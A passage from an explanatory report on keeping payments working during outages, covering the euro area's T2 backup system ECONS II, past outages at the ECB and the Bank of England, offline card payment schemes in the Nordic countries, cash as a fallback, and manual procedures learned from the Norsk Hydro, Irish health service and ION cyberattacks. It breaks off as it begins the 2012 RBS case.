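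A central bank can prepare for such a failure by keeping a complete second copy of the system at another site. It can also set up contingency settlement, a separate, simpler facility that settles only the most urgent payments while the main system is down. The euro area has both.

### How ECONS II works

T2 has two sites in each of two regions of Europe, according to the ECB's *T2 business continuity management*. If the region running T2 fails, the central banks aim to restart it in the other within two hours. If that doesn't work, they can open the Enhanced Contingency Solution (ECONS II), which runs on different infrastructure and in a different region from T2. ECONS II needs computers and a network but no AI, and bank employees type in their bank's payments themselves.

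4CB's *Enhanced Contingency Solution (ECONS II) User Detailed Functional Specifications* (2026) describes the backup system for T2. The 4CB are the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which run T2. Crisis managers from the ECB and the national central banks decide when to activate ECONS II. Once open, it takes over all settlement from T2, even if only part of T2 has failed.

Every account in ECONS II starts at zero because banks cannot access the money they hold in T2. A bank's central bank therefore has to supply money, typically by lending against securities or loans that the bank has pledged as collateral. A central bank's account, unlike a commercial bank's, may go below zero.

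A bank employee then enters each payment on a screen, and the central bank approves or refuses it. ECONS II settles an approved payment immediately, or rejects it if the account holds too little. Unlike T2, it has no queue, so someone has to notice the rejection and enter the payment again later. Staff need to work out beforehand which payments the balance can cover, and in what order.

Suppose a bank has €3 billion in T2 when T2 stops, and a clearing house calls for €150 million. The central bank credits the bank with €200 million in ECONS II, and the bank pays the clearing house. Later the clearing house returns €40 million. The bank now has €90 million, the clearing house has €110 million, and the central bank's account stands at −€200 million. These balances add up to zero, which a clerk can check with a printout and a calculator. The total should always be zero, because every account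 started at zero and every payment takes from one account what it adds to another.

Retail payment systems and clearing houses can also settle whole files of payments, which a central bank uploads for them. ECONS II debits all the paying banks before it credits anyone. If one bank can't pay, ECONS II reverses the debits and rejects the file. This prevents partial settlements, but one bank being €1 million short could delay thousands of people's wages.

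Only "critical" or "very critical" payments are supposed to go through. Reuters gives the examples of payments involving foreign currencies and margin calls (clearing houses' demands for cash). The central bank enforces the limit by requiring its approval for each payment. A bank that can't reach the screen can ask its central bank to enter payments on its behalf.

ECONS II can stay open for up to five business days. When T2 is ready again and both systems are on the same business date, the operator stops new payments, and ECONS II sends each account's final balance to T2. It resets the accounts to zero only after T2 confirms receipt. If T2 rejects the balances, ECONS II locks, and the operator either tries again or reopens it. The bank in the example would get its €90 million back in its main T2 account, which also holds the €3 billion.

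ECONS II isn't completely independent of T2. It gets its list of accounts from a database that T2 also uses, but keeps its own copy, which it updates daily. Banks reach it through the same kind of commercial network providers as T2, and the specification assumes that those networks are working. A bank that loses its network in the same incident would need another way to reach its central bank, such as a telephone, and staff there who can confirm who is calling.

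### 27 February 2025

Reuters reconstructed the day from interviews and the ECB's messages to banks. T2S, the platform that settles securities trades, crashed shortly after 8:00, and T2 crashed about two hours later. Crisis managers at the ECB and other central banks spent the morning on the phone and blamed errors in the database that the two systems share.

That diagnosis ruled out the obvious remedy of switching to the other region. The standby sites use a copy of the same data, so any errors in the records would have carried over. Staff checked the transactions one by one for the mistake while both systems stayed offline.

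At 11:30 the crisis managers activated ECONS II. It processed a few dozen payments, fewer than one for every 4,000 that T2 handles on a normal day, although some may have been very large. The ECB says that ECONS II supported critical payments, but that losing T2 and T2S together made it difficult to mobilise collateral. Every ECONS II account starts empty, so a shortage of usable collateral limits what a bank can pay, even if it has enough staff to enter the payments.

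The ECB established only in the afternoon that the database was fine. A storage hardware component had failed, and the mechanism that should have replaced it had failed at the same moment. The vendor called this unprecedented. The ECB ruled out foul play, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025).

Shortly before 16:00, staff began moving T2 and T2S to the backup. They finished at 17:15, settlement resumed at 18:00, and the business day stayed open until midnight. Central bank staff worked into the early morning to clear the backlog.

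T2 was therefore down for about eight hours and T2S for about ten. *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) gives the same figures. The ECB's annual report reverses them, which doesn't fit the timeline and is probably a mistake. Roughly six of T2's eight hours passed before anyone started the switch, which took two hours. If the managers had known at 10:00 what they knew at 16:00, banks might have been paying each other again by midday.

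Some payments settled too late for banks to process them on time on Friday. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly or poor, received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their wages or pensions late. Friday was payday for many public-sector workers and pensioners. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the outage had continued into Friday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that hadn't arrived. It would help if banks made that decision before an outage, at least for wages and benefits from employers and agencies they know well.

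The ECB's review of the incident produced 20 actions on monitoring, continuity, decision-making and communication. Most were in place by the end of 2025, and the storage vendor issued updates to fix the weakness. One action was a survey asking banks how late they could keep their own systems running. Keeping T2 open until midnight doesn't help a bank whose own systems have already switched to the next day. Of the 107 institutions that replied, 66 could continue until at least 22:00 without significant effort, but only 36 could continue until midnight.

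The survey gives crisis managers a deadline to count back from:

latest time to start preparing to close the day in ECONS II = 22:00 − hours needed to enter the critical payments

If entering them takes four hours, preparations have to start by 18:00, even if the engineers expect to repair T2 by 19:00. In June 2026 the ECB was still working out how many hours banks and central banks would need.

### The failures of 2020 and 2026

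The slow switch in 2025 was disappointing because the central banks had spent years correcting the same weakness. *TARGET Services incidents in 2020* (Katsalirou, 2021) lists five major incidents. TARGET2 stopped for two hours in March, six in August and ten in October. In May, T2S produced negative balances, and in November, euro funds couldn't reach T2S before its overnight run. *TARGET2 Incident on 13th of November 2020* (Debeaumont, 2020) reports that the crisis managers let T2S continue without the funds after three hours had passed with no solution.

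The worst outage, in October, began at 14:40, and the first message to banks went out at 15:30 (Erl, 2020, *TARGET2 incident on 23 October 2020*). By 16:30 the managers had learned that ECONS, as the emergency facility was then called, was also unavailable. Staff kept trying to restart TARGET2 at the second German site until 20:30, when they gave up and began switching to Italy. The technical part of that switch took another two hours.

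Finextra's *ECB blames third party network device for Target2 collapse* (2020) reports that a software defect in an outside supplier's network device caused the outage. BTW Media adds that a new setting triggered the defect and that both German sites depended on the affected network. The setting had worked on six of the eight devices. The supplier had known about the defect since May, but the release notes available to the operators didn't mention it.

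The consultancy Deloitte reviewed all five incidents. ECB (2021) describes them as IT failures rather than cyber attacks, and reports that Deloitte found weaknesses in continuity management, tests of switching between sites, and crisis communication. BTW Media says the review also found no test environment for network changes and no clear point at which managers had to decide whether to switch sites before the two-hour target expired. Auditors and supervisors also made recommendations, and the central banks responded with 155 actions, according to Katsalirou (2023) in *Update on the implementation of the action plan*.

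Some of this work helped. The emergency facility was unavailable in October 2020, but in February 2025 it opened about an hour and a half after T2 failed. The decision to change region was no faster, coming just under six hours after the failure in 2020 and about six hours after it in 2025. The two failures had different causes, and in 2025 the managers had a sensible reason to wait. But both times they tried to understand the fault before switching, and that took most of the day.

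The faulty software update of summer 2026 caused two more outages, one in the early hours of 29 June and another a week later that disrupted settlement in euro and Danish kroner. The Paypers reported that one bank's treasurer still saw some delays at the start of business on 6 July. These outages were much milder than the one in 2025. An identical standby gives little protection against this kind of fault, because if both regions run the updated software, switching between them changes the hardware but leaves the defect in place.

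### The Bank of England in 2014

During its outage on 20 October 2014, the Bank of England decided not to use its standby, which differed from its main system. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) traces the failure to a weekend change that transferred one bank's membership of CHAPS, the British large-payment scheme, to another bank. Staff had to add one member and delete another. They often added members but rarely deleted them, and the deletion exposed three hidden software defects.

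The system opened at 06:00 on Monday, and staff detected an error two minutes later. The settlement process had restarted unexpectedly, and nobody was sure why payments were settling or how many had settled. Before staff could correct the settings, they had to reconcile the banks' accounts in detail. They had no prepared scripts or templates for this, which prolonged the outage to about nine hours.

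Many of the sterling payments to CLS, a service that settles foreign exchange trades, were still outstanding when the system failed and couldn't wait for the repair. Staff completed them using manual arrangements agreed beforehand. The payments were about an hour and a half late for the service deadlines of two Asian markets that close early, but there were no financial penalties. Manual operation worked here because the payments were few and urgent, and everyone involved already knew the procedure.

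The standby system, MIRS, came from the financial messaging company Swift. Staff had it ready by 13:00, but the Bank of England chose to continue repairing the main system. The Bank's *Independent review of RTGS outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) explains that the main barrier to switching was that the Bank hadn't adequately tested moving back from MIRS during the week. Switching on a Monday might therefore have meant staying on MIRS for days. Deloitte recommended testing the return so that the Bank could "switch and fix", running payments on the standby while engineers repaired the main system.

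Continuing the repair worked reasonably well. The Bank kept the system open until 20:00 instead of 16:20 and settled all 142,759 payments, worth £289.3 billion. However, 30% of the 157 responses to a Law Society survey reported a home purchase that wasn't completed until the next day or later. The survey wasn't representative, but Deloitte used it to estimate that about 700 sales might have been affected. By March 2015 the Bank had paid nine compensation claims, totalling £4,056.89.

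If the engineers had needed two more days, the decision would look much worse. A standby system that is hard to switch back from is useful only in a disaster, and at 13:00 on the first day nobody knows whether the fault is one.

### An identical standby or a different one

An identical standby can carry all the traffic, and banks barely have to change what they do, but a fault in anything it shares with the main system can stop both. Suppose each system has one chance in 1,000 of failing on a given working day. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same day about once in a million working days. If one failure in ten came from something they share, such as a software update, both would fail about once in 10,000 working days, or roughly every 40 years, which is a hundred times as often.

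| Standby | What it shares with the main system | What it can carry | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second site in the same region | Software, data and some network equipment | All payments | A network fault, as in October 2020 |
| Site in the other region | Software and data | All payments | Corrupted records or a faulty update |
| ECONS II | Account list and outside network providers | Critical payments only | Loss of the network, or too little usable collateral |

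In February 2025, the identical standby in the other region was healthy and would have worked, but the managers couldn't be sure of that until they had diagnosed the fault. A different system with its own balances can open during the diagnosis, as ECONS II did, though it handled only a few dozen payments. Neither standby could have replaced the other that day, because ECONS II couldn't have cleared the backlog and the other region wasn't available for the morning's margin calls.

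Designers can make the copies slightly less alike. They could install each update in one region a week before the other, so that if the update is faulty, the second region still has the older version. This wouldn't work for an update that changes the format of payment messages, because banks can't send both formats at once. Designers could also delay copying data by 15 minutes, which would give staff a chance to stop corrupted records from spreading. But after a sudden hardware failure, the standby would lack the last 15 minutes of payments (about 7,000 on an average day in T2), and somebody would have to reconstruct them.

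The Philippines adopted another design in April 2026. Its rules combine a two-hour trigger, netting and paying agents (institutions that pay on behalf of others). Netting replaces many payments with the difference between them. If bank A owes B 100 million pesos, B owes C 80 million, and C owes A 70 million, the debts total 250 million. After netting, A pays 30 million, of which B receives 20 million and C 10 million. People can do this arithmetic in a spreadsheet, and the banks need far less cash than if they paid each debt in full. But nothing is final until A pays. If A collapses first, B and C have to work out their positions again, whereas each payment in ECONS II is final as soon as it settles.

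A time trigger is worth copying for any kind of standby system. It wouldn't have made the managers open ECONS II any sooner in February 2025, because they did so within two hours anyway. But a similar limit on the change of region would have forced a decision around noon. The managers might still have refused, with good reason, to switch regions while they suspected the database was at fault. However, they would have had to say what evidence would change their minds, and someone might have checked the storage hardware earlier.

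Banks face the same choice when they back up a fraud model. A second copy would repeat the model's mistakes, but a bank can switch to fixed rules as soon as it distrusts the model, even if nobody knows yet what went wrong.

Adding a standby can also damage the main system. Deloitte traced the three defects in the Bank of England's software to changes made in 2013 and 2014, including the work to connect MIRS. ECONS II keeps its connection to the main system fairly small. Account details go in once a day while it is closed, and balances come out when a session ends. Each further link would make the emergency service more convenient but would also give faults another way to spread between the systems.

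## Paying in shops when the networks are down

Central bank staff can type a few dozen urgent payments into an emergency system, but a supermarket has a queue of people who want to take their food home now. The shop's options depend on what has failed. If the card issuer has lost only its AI fraud scores, its ordinary software can still check the balance and apply fixed rules, and shoppers may not notice the failure. As more systems fail, the decision to approve a payment has to be made closer to the till.

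| What has failed | How the shopper can pay | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's AI scoring | By card as usual | The issuer's fixed rules |
| The issuer's computers | By card, with stand-in approval | The card network |
| The shop's data connection | By card, with offline approval | The card's chip and the terminal |
| The electricity or the tills | With cash or a paper voucher | The cashier |

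### Stand-in approval

When an issuer doesn't answer in time, the card network can approve or refuse the purchase on its behalf. The issuer sets the rules beforehand, such as a limit on each purchase, a daily limit for each card and the types of shop to refuse. Once the issuer is back, the network sends it the list of approvals, and the issuer posts them to its customers' accounts. The issuer normally bears the loss if a customer turns out not to have the money, because it chose the limits.

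Stand-in approval can work entirely on fixed rules, but in 2020 Visa introduced a version that uses deep learning to imitate the decisions the issuer would probably have made. An issuer that uses this version has backed up one AI system with another, so it should find out whether the network would still apply the fixed rules if Visa's model failed too.

In Visa's *Furthering digital payment resilience in Europe*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman recommends that payment firms consider products that keep payments working during disruptions. Visa sells such products, but the advice is sensible. Oliver Wyman also recommends looking for single points of failure. The card network is itself one, and when it is down, it can't process payments on behalf of other firms whose systems have failed.

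### What the chip checks

If the shop can't reach the network either, the card and the terminal may be able to complete the purchase between them. Most payment chips follow a common standard called EMV, and an offline purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The terminal sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key. The terminal checks the signature using the card network's public key, which it already holds. A simple copy of the card would fail because it lacks the secret key.
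2. The terminal checks the expiry date and whether the issuer allows this kind of purchase.
3. The shopper types in the PIN, and the chip compares it with the PIN it stores.
4. The terminal compares the price with its floor limit, the largest purchase it may accept without contacting the issuer.
5. The chip checks how many offline purchases it has approved since it last reached the issuer, and how much they came to. If both figures are within the issuer's limits, it approves the purchase and produces a code that the issuer can verify later.
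6. The terminal stores the purchase and the code, and sends them on when the connection returns.

All of this is deterministic. The weakness is that the chip can't check the customer's balance or whether the customer reported the card stolen that morning. The issuer's fraud model can score the stored purchases when they arrive, but the customer already has the goods by then, so at best it can stop the next purchase.

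The issuer usually bears the loss on a purchase that the chip approved within its limits. Some terminals let a shop accept a card without the chip's approval and request authorisation later. If the issuer then refuses, the shop usually loses the money. The cashier may see much the same screen in both cases, so the shop should ask its payment provider which method its terminals use. A shop also needs to look after its terminals during a long outage, because if one breaks, the payments stored on it from several days' sales could be lost.

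### Setting the limit

An issuer can estimate its losses from offline purchases as follows:

expected loss = customers who overspend × average overspending × share never recovered + stolen cards in use × limit per card

A hypothetical card issuer is preparing for a three-day outage. It assumes that customers would use 400,000 of its cards offline and that 4,000 of those customers would spend more than they have. They would overspend by an average of €30, €50 or €80, depending on the cards' offline spending limit, and the issuer would permanently lose 20% of that money. It also assumes that thieves who know the PINs would spend up to the limit on each of 200 stolen cards.

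| Limit per card | Average spending | Total purchases | Loss from overspending | Loss from theft | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €40 | €16 million | €24,000 | €10,000 | €34,000 |
| €150 | €60 | €24 million | €40,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| €300 | €70 | €28 million | €64,000 | €60,000 | €124,000 |

Raising the limit from €50 to €150 allows another €8 million of purchases and costs €36,000, or 0.45% of the extra spending. Going from €150 to €300 allows only €4 million more and costs €54,000, or 1.35%. The rate is higher for the second increase because most people don't need €300 of food in three days, but a thief will spend the full amount.

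EU law caps the fee that an issuer receives on a consumer debit card purchase at 0.2% of the price. With a €150 limit, this issuer would earn at most €48,000 in fees and lose €70,000. It would lose slightly more than it earned even with a €50 limit. A bank that considered only its own profit might therefore switch off offline approval, although the loss is tiny compared with the value of keeping €24 million of shopping going. This may be one reason central banks have had to press for offline payments.

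A long, well-known outage would also attract criminals. If thieves used ten times as many stolen cards, the loss with the €150 limit would rise to €340,000, or 1.4% of purchases. That loss is bearable, and criminals can't get past the limit on each card unless they break the chip itself.

### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began work on offline card payments in autumn 2024. Its *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* set out the aim that, by 1 July 2026, people could buy essential goods by card during disruptions of up to seven days. The aim covered at least everyone over 18 with a card from a bank subject to the Riksbank's contingency rules. Banks and other firms agreed to the plan in October 2025, and the scheme started on schedule, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026).

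The scheme covers food, medicine and fuel at staffed stations. Dagens PS's *Betalkortet försvinner* (2026) reports that the scheme includes the great majority of adults' Visa and Mastercard cards from participating issuers. Shoppers must insert a physical card and enter the PIN, and the chip approves purchases up to a set amount. Swedbank Pay's *Offline payments* states that contactless cards and phones don't work offline under the scheme, so people who always pay by phone need to carry a card and remember its PIN.

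In its *Payments Report 2026* (2026), published in March, the Riksbank was still urging all the parties to meet their commitments by July. It had also started to investigate an offline version of Swish, the country's popular mobile payment service. Offline purchases became possible under the agreement in July, but how well they work will depend on whether thousands of shops have terminals with the right settings.

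Offline cards may not help when the shop's connection works but the bank can't process payments. In April 2026, a fault at an outside supplier blocked payments and Swish transfers at Swedbank, one of Sweden's largest banks. Dagens PS's *Sverige extremt sårbart när kontanterna försvinner* (2026) quotes a customer who had to borrow from her son's travel money to buy medicine and milk. Stand-in approval might keep cards working in such a case, but a second card from another bank would be better. The Riksbank advises households to have cards on two different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, where possible.

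From 1 July 2026, Iceland's scheme lets adults spend up to 50,000 krónur (roughly €350) per card offline on necessities such as groceries, fuel and medicine, according to RegAlert (2026), and issuers may set a higher limit. Cards issued earlier must be used for one purchase with a PIN before they work offline. Someone who only ever taps a card or phone could easily have made no such purchase before an outage.

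Denmark's central bank wants to go further and has been working with retailers and payment firms to make all the major card types work offline in large retail chains and pharmacies. RegTech Africa reports that the plan has a year-end target and also includes Apple Pay and Google Pay. Phone payments would make the fallback much more useful to people who have stopped carrying cards, as long as their phones are charged.

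### A survey of 25 central banks

In a survey of 25 central banks, more than 70% said that a 24-hour outage at their country's biggest payment provider would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). OMFIF, a think tank that works with central banks, and the company Giesecke+Devrient published the survey on 1 December 2026.

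In this small sample, only two central banks (8%) expected offline payments to be widely available in such an outage. Boursorama's *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques* reports that the other 92% were evenly split between those expecting no offline payments and those expecting limited or private services.

A Reuters story on Boursorama describes the imagined event as a total failure of the main payment systems. In many countries, an outage at one provider may come close to that. IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026) reports that in 57% of the markets surveyed, three providers handle three quarters of the transaction volume.

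The survey also found that 71% of the central banks wanted public intervention on offline payments. Giesecke+Devrient would benefit from this because it sells banknote and payment technology. With its partners Nexi and Capgemini, it also ranked first in the ECB's tender for the offline part of a digital euro, according to FF News' *ECB Taps G+D Partnership for Digital Euro Resilience*. These commercial interests are a good reason to be careful with the survey's policy conclusions. The survey's finding that offline payments are scarce has some independent support. Tronco notes that Federal Reserve staff found no fully offline digital payment system in production in August 2024.

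### Offline digital currency

The systems the Federal Reserve staff did find were hybrids, which record a purchase offline but need a connection later to settle it. Offline card payments work the same way. After the sale, the shop has a claim on the issuer and has to wait for its money.

An offline digital currency would store the money itself on a secure chip in a card or phone. When a shopper paid €20, her chip would subtract €20 and the shop's chip would add it, with no bank or network involved. The shop wouldn't need to check her bank balance, because she couldn't spend more than her chip held.

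Someone who breaks into a chip could spend the same €20 repeatedly. The shops' chips might accept every copy because they can't check a central record during the outage. In *The offline digital euro*, Golemanov (2026) asks what remains if the secure chip fails, and wants key questions settled before the design is fixed. A low limit on each chip would reduce the damage from one stolen or broken device, but not if an attacker could make thousands of copies. Central banks haven't settled who would absorb the loss.

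*When the lights go out, how will Europeans access their money?* (Diakantonis, 2026) urges the EU and the UK to develop compatible offline currencies. Giesecke+Devrient points to a successful trial in Ghana, according to IT-Online's *How to unlock the potential of digital cash* (2025). But a digital euro won't arrive in time for shops that need a fallback this winter.

### The Iberian blackout and the case for cash

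Shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It took until the next morning to restore nearly all of it. Some card terminals ran on batteries for a while, but many tills, routers and mobile phone masts stopped. Many shops closed or accepted only cash. Cash machines without power couldn't pay out, so people depended heavily on the notes they already had.

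Offline cards would have solved only part of this problem. A battery-powered terminal can approve purchases without a network, but it won't last seven days without charging, and the shop also needs a way to add up the bill. In 2021 a cyberattack stopped about 800 Swedish supermarkets from operating for a time, according to mobiFlip's *Schweden vollzieht die Bargeld-Wende* (2026). The attack disabled their tills, so customers couldn't pay with cash either. A printed price list, a calculator and a cash box would let a shop sell at least bread, milk and nappies.

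A shop can also sell on credit. The cashier fills in a numbered paper voucher with the customer's name and phone number and the amount owed, the customer signs it, and both keep a copy. The shop bears the loss if the customer never pays, so this suits a village pharmacy better than a motorway petrol station. People in Ireland did this on a much larger scale during the 1970 bank strike, when for about six months they accepted cheques from each other that they couldn't clear. Unlike cashiers in a city supermarket, Irish shopkeepers and publicans often knew who could be trusted to pay.

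Cash is the simplest way for strangers to pay each other when the networks are down, because the payment is final and neither side needs a working device. In *Keep calm and carry cash*, the ECB economists Faella and Zamora-Pérez found that the public's demand for banknotes jumped in several sudden crises, including the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the pandemic. In those cases, people partly wanted a safe place for their savings. The blackout, which the study also covers, is better evidence that cash is useful for everyday purchases. According to the study, authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland recommend holding €70 to €100 per household member, or enough for about three days of basic needs.

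The Riksbank recommends keeping at least 1,000 kronor (about €90) in cash per adult. According to Dagens PS, a family with two adults and two children needs about 2,500 kronor a week for food, so the recommended 2,000 kronor for its two adults would last between five and six days. Most Swedish households have less than 1,000 kronor in cash at home.

### What it costs to keep cash

If cash is to serve as a fallback, somebody has to pay for it even when the networks are working. Vans, cash machines and counting centres cost almost as much to run when people use them less. A country of ten million people might spend €100 million a year on 5,000 cash machines, at an assumed €20,000 each. With 500 million withdrawals a year, each withdrawal costs 20 cents. If withdrawals fall to 100 million, each costs €1, and banks have good reason to remove machines.

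Cash use is falling in much of Europe. Koroes's *Cards overtake cash at eurozone points of sale* (2026) reports that cards have overtaken cash in euro-area shops. Only 5% of Swedes paid cash for their most recent shop purchase, down from 40% fifteen years ago. Realtid's *Nytt betalsystem i Sverige från och med sommaren* (2026) calls cash the most robust means of payment in a crisis but notes that it costs banks and shops more to handle.

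Giesecke+Devrient promotes a study that finds nearly three euros of economic value for every euro in the cash system, but the company sells banknote technology and so has an interest in a high estimate. It may be more useful to treat the cash network as insurance. In the example above, it costs each resident €10 a year, which seems reasonable if it lets people buy food during a week-long outage.

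But it would have to cope with that week. If each of the 5,000 machines holds €40,000, they hold €200 million, enough for two million people to withdraw €100 each. The other eight million would have to wait for the vans. The OMFIF survey report warns that shrinking cash networks may not be able to handle a surge in demand. Cash that people already have at home reduces the rush. Finland has looked into cash machines that keep working during digital outages.

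Shops also need to prepare. Since 1 July 2026, Swedish law has required food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed tills. A shop where 5% of customers usually pay cash would need about twenty times its usual change if everyone paid cash. It could ask customers to round up, or keep a few extra bags of coins in the safe.

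## Working by hand and returning to normal

A bank that makes payments by hand must enter each one in its books afterwards. Few published accounts describe a bank doing this for days, so the most useful cases come from an aluminium company, a health service and a supplier of trading software. All three lost the use of ordinary computers rather than AI.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes an attack on the Norwegian company's network with ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants, and others switched to manual operation. The company shut down its network to contain the attack. Workers took old manuals out of filing cabinets, and some plants called in retired employees.

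Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* reports that four of the company's five business areas kept production close to normal by using laborious manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses. According to *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019), it too was approaching normal production nine days after the attack. The attack also affected some payroll, treasury and reporting systems. The company's estimates of the cost range from 650 million kroner, in its earnings release, to about 800 million (roughly €80 million).

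The production figures make manual work look easier than it was. Computer Weekly quotes the finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, as saying that near-normal output took "a lot of extra effort from all our personnel". Factory workers could also walk across the floor and see what they had already made, whereas a payment clerk can't see which payments have left the bank unless somebody wrote them down.

### The Irish health service, 2021

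On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. The HSE switched off its whole network, including systems the attack hadn't reached. The network had over 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations.

Paper records kept basic care going during the cyber attack on the HSE. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board, found that the services best able to continue were probably those that still used paper records. For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups with 36 health workers. One who worked in the community called the attack's effect "negligible", and another said staff had more time to sit and talk with residents. In hospitals, many staff had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them to use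 newly invented forms.

Radiotherapy had some of the worst problems. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes how the five public centres lost all access to the list of patients they were treating. The attack interrupted treatment for 513 people. Staff used the national media to ask patients to ring in, asked them how many sessions they had received, and searched confidential waste bins for printouts. The national team quickly wrote one priority list so that every centre would resume treatment in the same order. All five had reopened by 30 May, 11 working days after the attack. Flavin and colleagues recommend keeping details of current patients on a separate computer.

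Some services had backups, but these held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data and soon went out of date. Staff often couldn't get to the recovery instructions because nobody had printed them. Without prompts from the software, staff sometimes left information out. PwC expected some paper records to be duplicated, incomplete or wrong. It also reports that one surgeon asked where a patient was when that patient had already had the operation.

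The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but the HSE did not finish decrypting its servers until 21 September, 130 days after the attack. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the HSE's costs in 2021 at €37 million of running costs and €14 million of investment. These figures exclude the independently run voluntary hospitals. The HSE couldn't say how much staff time went into keeping paper records and typing them in later, which would be the most useful figure for a bank planning for manual operation.

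### ION, 2023

On 31 January 2023, back-office staff at a bank in London found that their software for processing futures trades had stopped working. They told the supplier, ION, and waited hours for an email confirming that the system was down, according to Risk.net's *Hacked off* (2023). Ransomware had infected ION's systems. Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023) reports that firms that normally cleared hundreds of billions of dollars in trades a day had to process them by hand. The trades were in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil.

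Firms could still process trades, but they struggled to report them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, collects daily reports on large positions, and some firms no longer had enough information to complete them. CFTC staff told these firms to file their best estimates and send revised reports once their systems worked again. The staff also delayed a weekly public report on traders' positions. In a later statement, the CFTC said that the impact at ION had been mitigated but that the weekly report would stay delayed until firms could report all their trades. There seems to be no public estimate of what the manual work cost.

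Estimates were a sensible compromise because everyone knew which figures were provisional and who had to correct them. During an outage, a bank can likewise write "estimate" beside any unconfirmed balance in its own reports.

### A card for the payment desk

The London bank's wait is a good reason to let a named duty manager start manual operation after, say, 15 minutes without working payments, whether or not the supplier has confirmed a fault. The clerks then need a printed card with one action per line. An invented bank might use this one:

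1. Take the next numbered form. Never skip, reuse or throw away a number.
2. Copy the customer's instruction into the boxes. If a box doesn't apply, write "none".
3. Ring the customer on the number in the printed directory. Ask them to tell you the amount and the account.
4. If the amount is above €50,000 and the payee isn't on the approved list, take the form to the duty manager.
5. Check that the running balance covers the payment.
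6. Give the form and the original instruction to a second person, who compares them.
7. The second person releases the payment, with the form number as its reference.
8. Write the payment in the log and work out the new balance.

The second person has to check the form against the original instruction, because the form alone won't show whether the first clerk miscopied a digit. They release the payment through whatever route still works, such as the central bank's emergency screen.

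The card, directory, blank forms and list of approved payees go in a paper folder. Balances and payments due change too quickly for paper, so the bank can copy them every hour to a laptop that it otherwise keeps disconnected from the network. If the main system fails just before the next copy, staff have to reconstruct nearly an hour of payments. The folder and the laptop both belong in a safe because they contain customers' details.

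PwC recommends designing manual workarounds so that staff can quickly put the data back into the main system. For a payment form, that means arranging the boxes in the same order as the fields on the usual entry screen. Requiring staff to fill in every box partly replaces the software's prompts.

The log lets anyone find out whether a payment has gone, which was the kind of question the Irish surgeon had to ask. Its first few lines might look like this:

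| Form | Time | Payment | Amount | Entered / checked | Balance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 10:00 | Opening balance, from the 09:00 copy (estimate) | – | AK / JB | €2,000,000 |
| M-001 | 10:12 | Wages at a bakery | €38,400 | AK / JB | €1,961,600 |
| M-002 | 10:19 | Void: wrong account number, see M-003 | – | AK / JB | €1,961,600 |
| M-003 | 10:26 | House purchase, approved by duty manager | €310,000 | AK / JB | €1,651,600 |
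| M-004 | 10:35 | Supplier to a clinic | €9,200 | JB / AK | €1,642,400 |

A spoiled form stays in the folder, so a gap in the numbers always means a form is missing. If the bank opens a second desk, it should divide the balance between the two. Otherwise both desks could spend the same €1.6 million.

A bank that has lost only its AI doesn't need most of these manual procedures, because its ordinary software still numbers payments, updates balances and rejects duplicates. For payments that people now have to judge, clerks still need the call-back, the value limit, the second person and a written reason for each decision.

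### Fraud against the manual desk

A false instruction is more likely to get past a bank during an outage, because some of the usual checks are missing and staff expect strange requests. After the Irish attack, health workers kept services running partly by setting up Gmail accounts and using WhatsApp and their own phones, but anybody can open a Gmail account in a doctor's name. The attackers had also stolen data, which can make an impostor more convincing. Norsk Hydro urged its partners to be cautious after it was attacked, according to a headline in Computer Weekly. Little published evidence shows how often criminals exploit manual operation, so the case for these precautions rests mainly on how easy the fraud would be.

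Suppose a fraudster emails the desk, posing as a customer's finance director. The fraudster claims to be using a new address because the company's systems are down too, and asks the bank to send €48,000 to a new supplier. If a clerk rings the phone number in the email signature, the fraudster will confirm the request. The clerk should instead use the directory printed before the outage to reach the real finance director, who knows nothing about the payment. Clerks should check incoming calls the same way, including calls from colleagues. Software can now imitate voices, so a clerk should hang up and ring back on the directory number even if the caller sounds exactly like the head of payments.

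Some of the most urgent payments are very large, so the bank can't apply the same value limit to every payee. A clearing house, for example, may need €150 million within the hour. Its account details rarely change, so the bank can put it on the approved list in advance and allow large payments to it. For all other payees, the duty manager must ring a second known contact at the customer before approving any payment above €50,000. If five false instructions within that limit fool both clerks, the loss is at most €250,000.

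Two clerks who always work together could plan a theft. Changing the pairs every few hours makes this harder and gives people a break from each other.

### How RBS fell three weeks behind

In June 2012, a batch scheduler, the software that puts each night's account updates in the right order, failed at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group. Staff took far longer to clear the resulting backlog than it had taken to build up. Two of the group's banks, NatWest and Ulster Bank, shared the scheduler. The FCA's 2014 penalty notice describes the failure.

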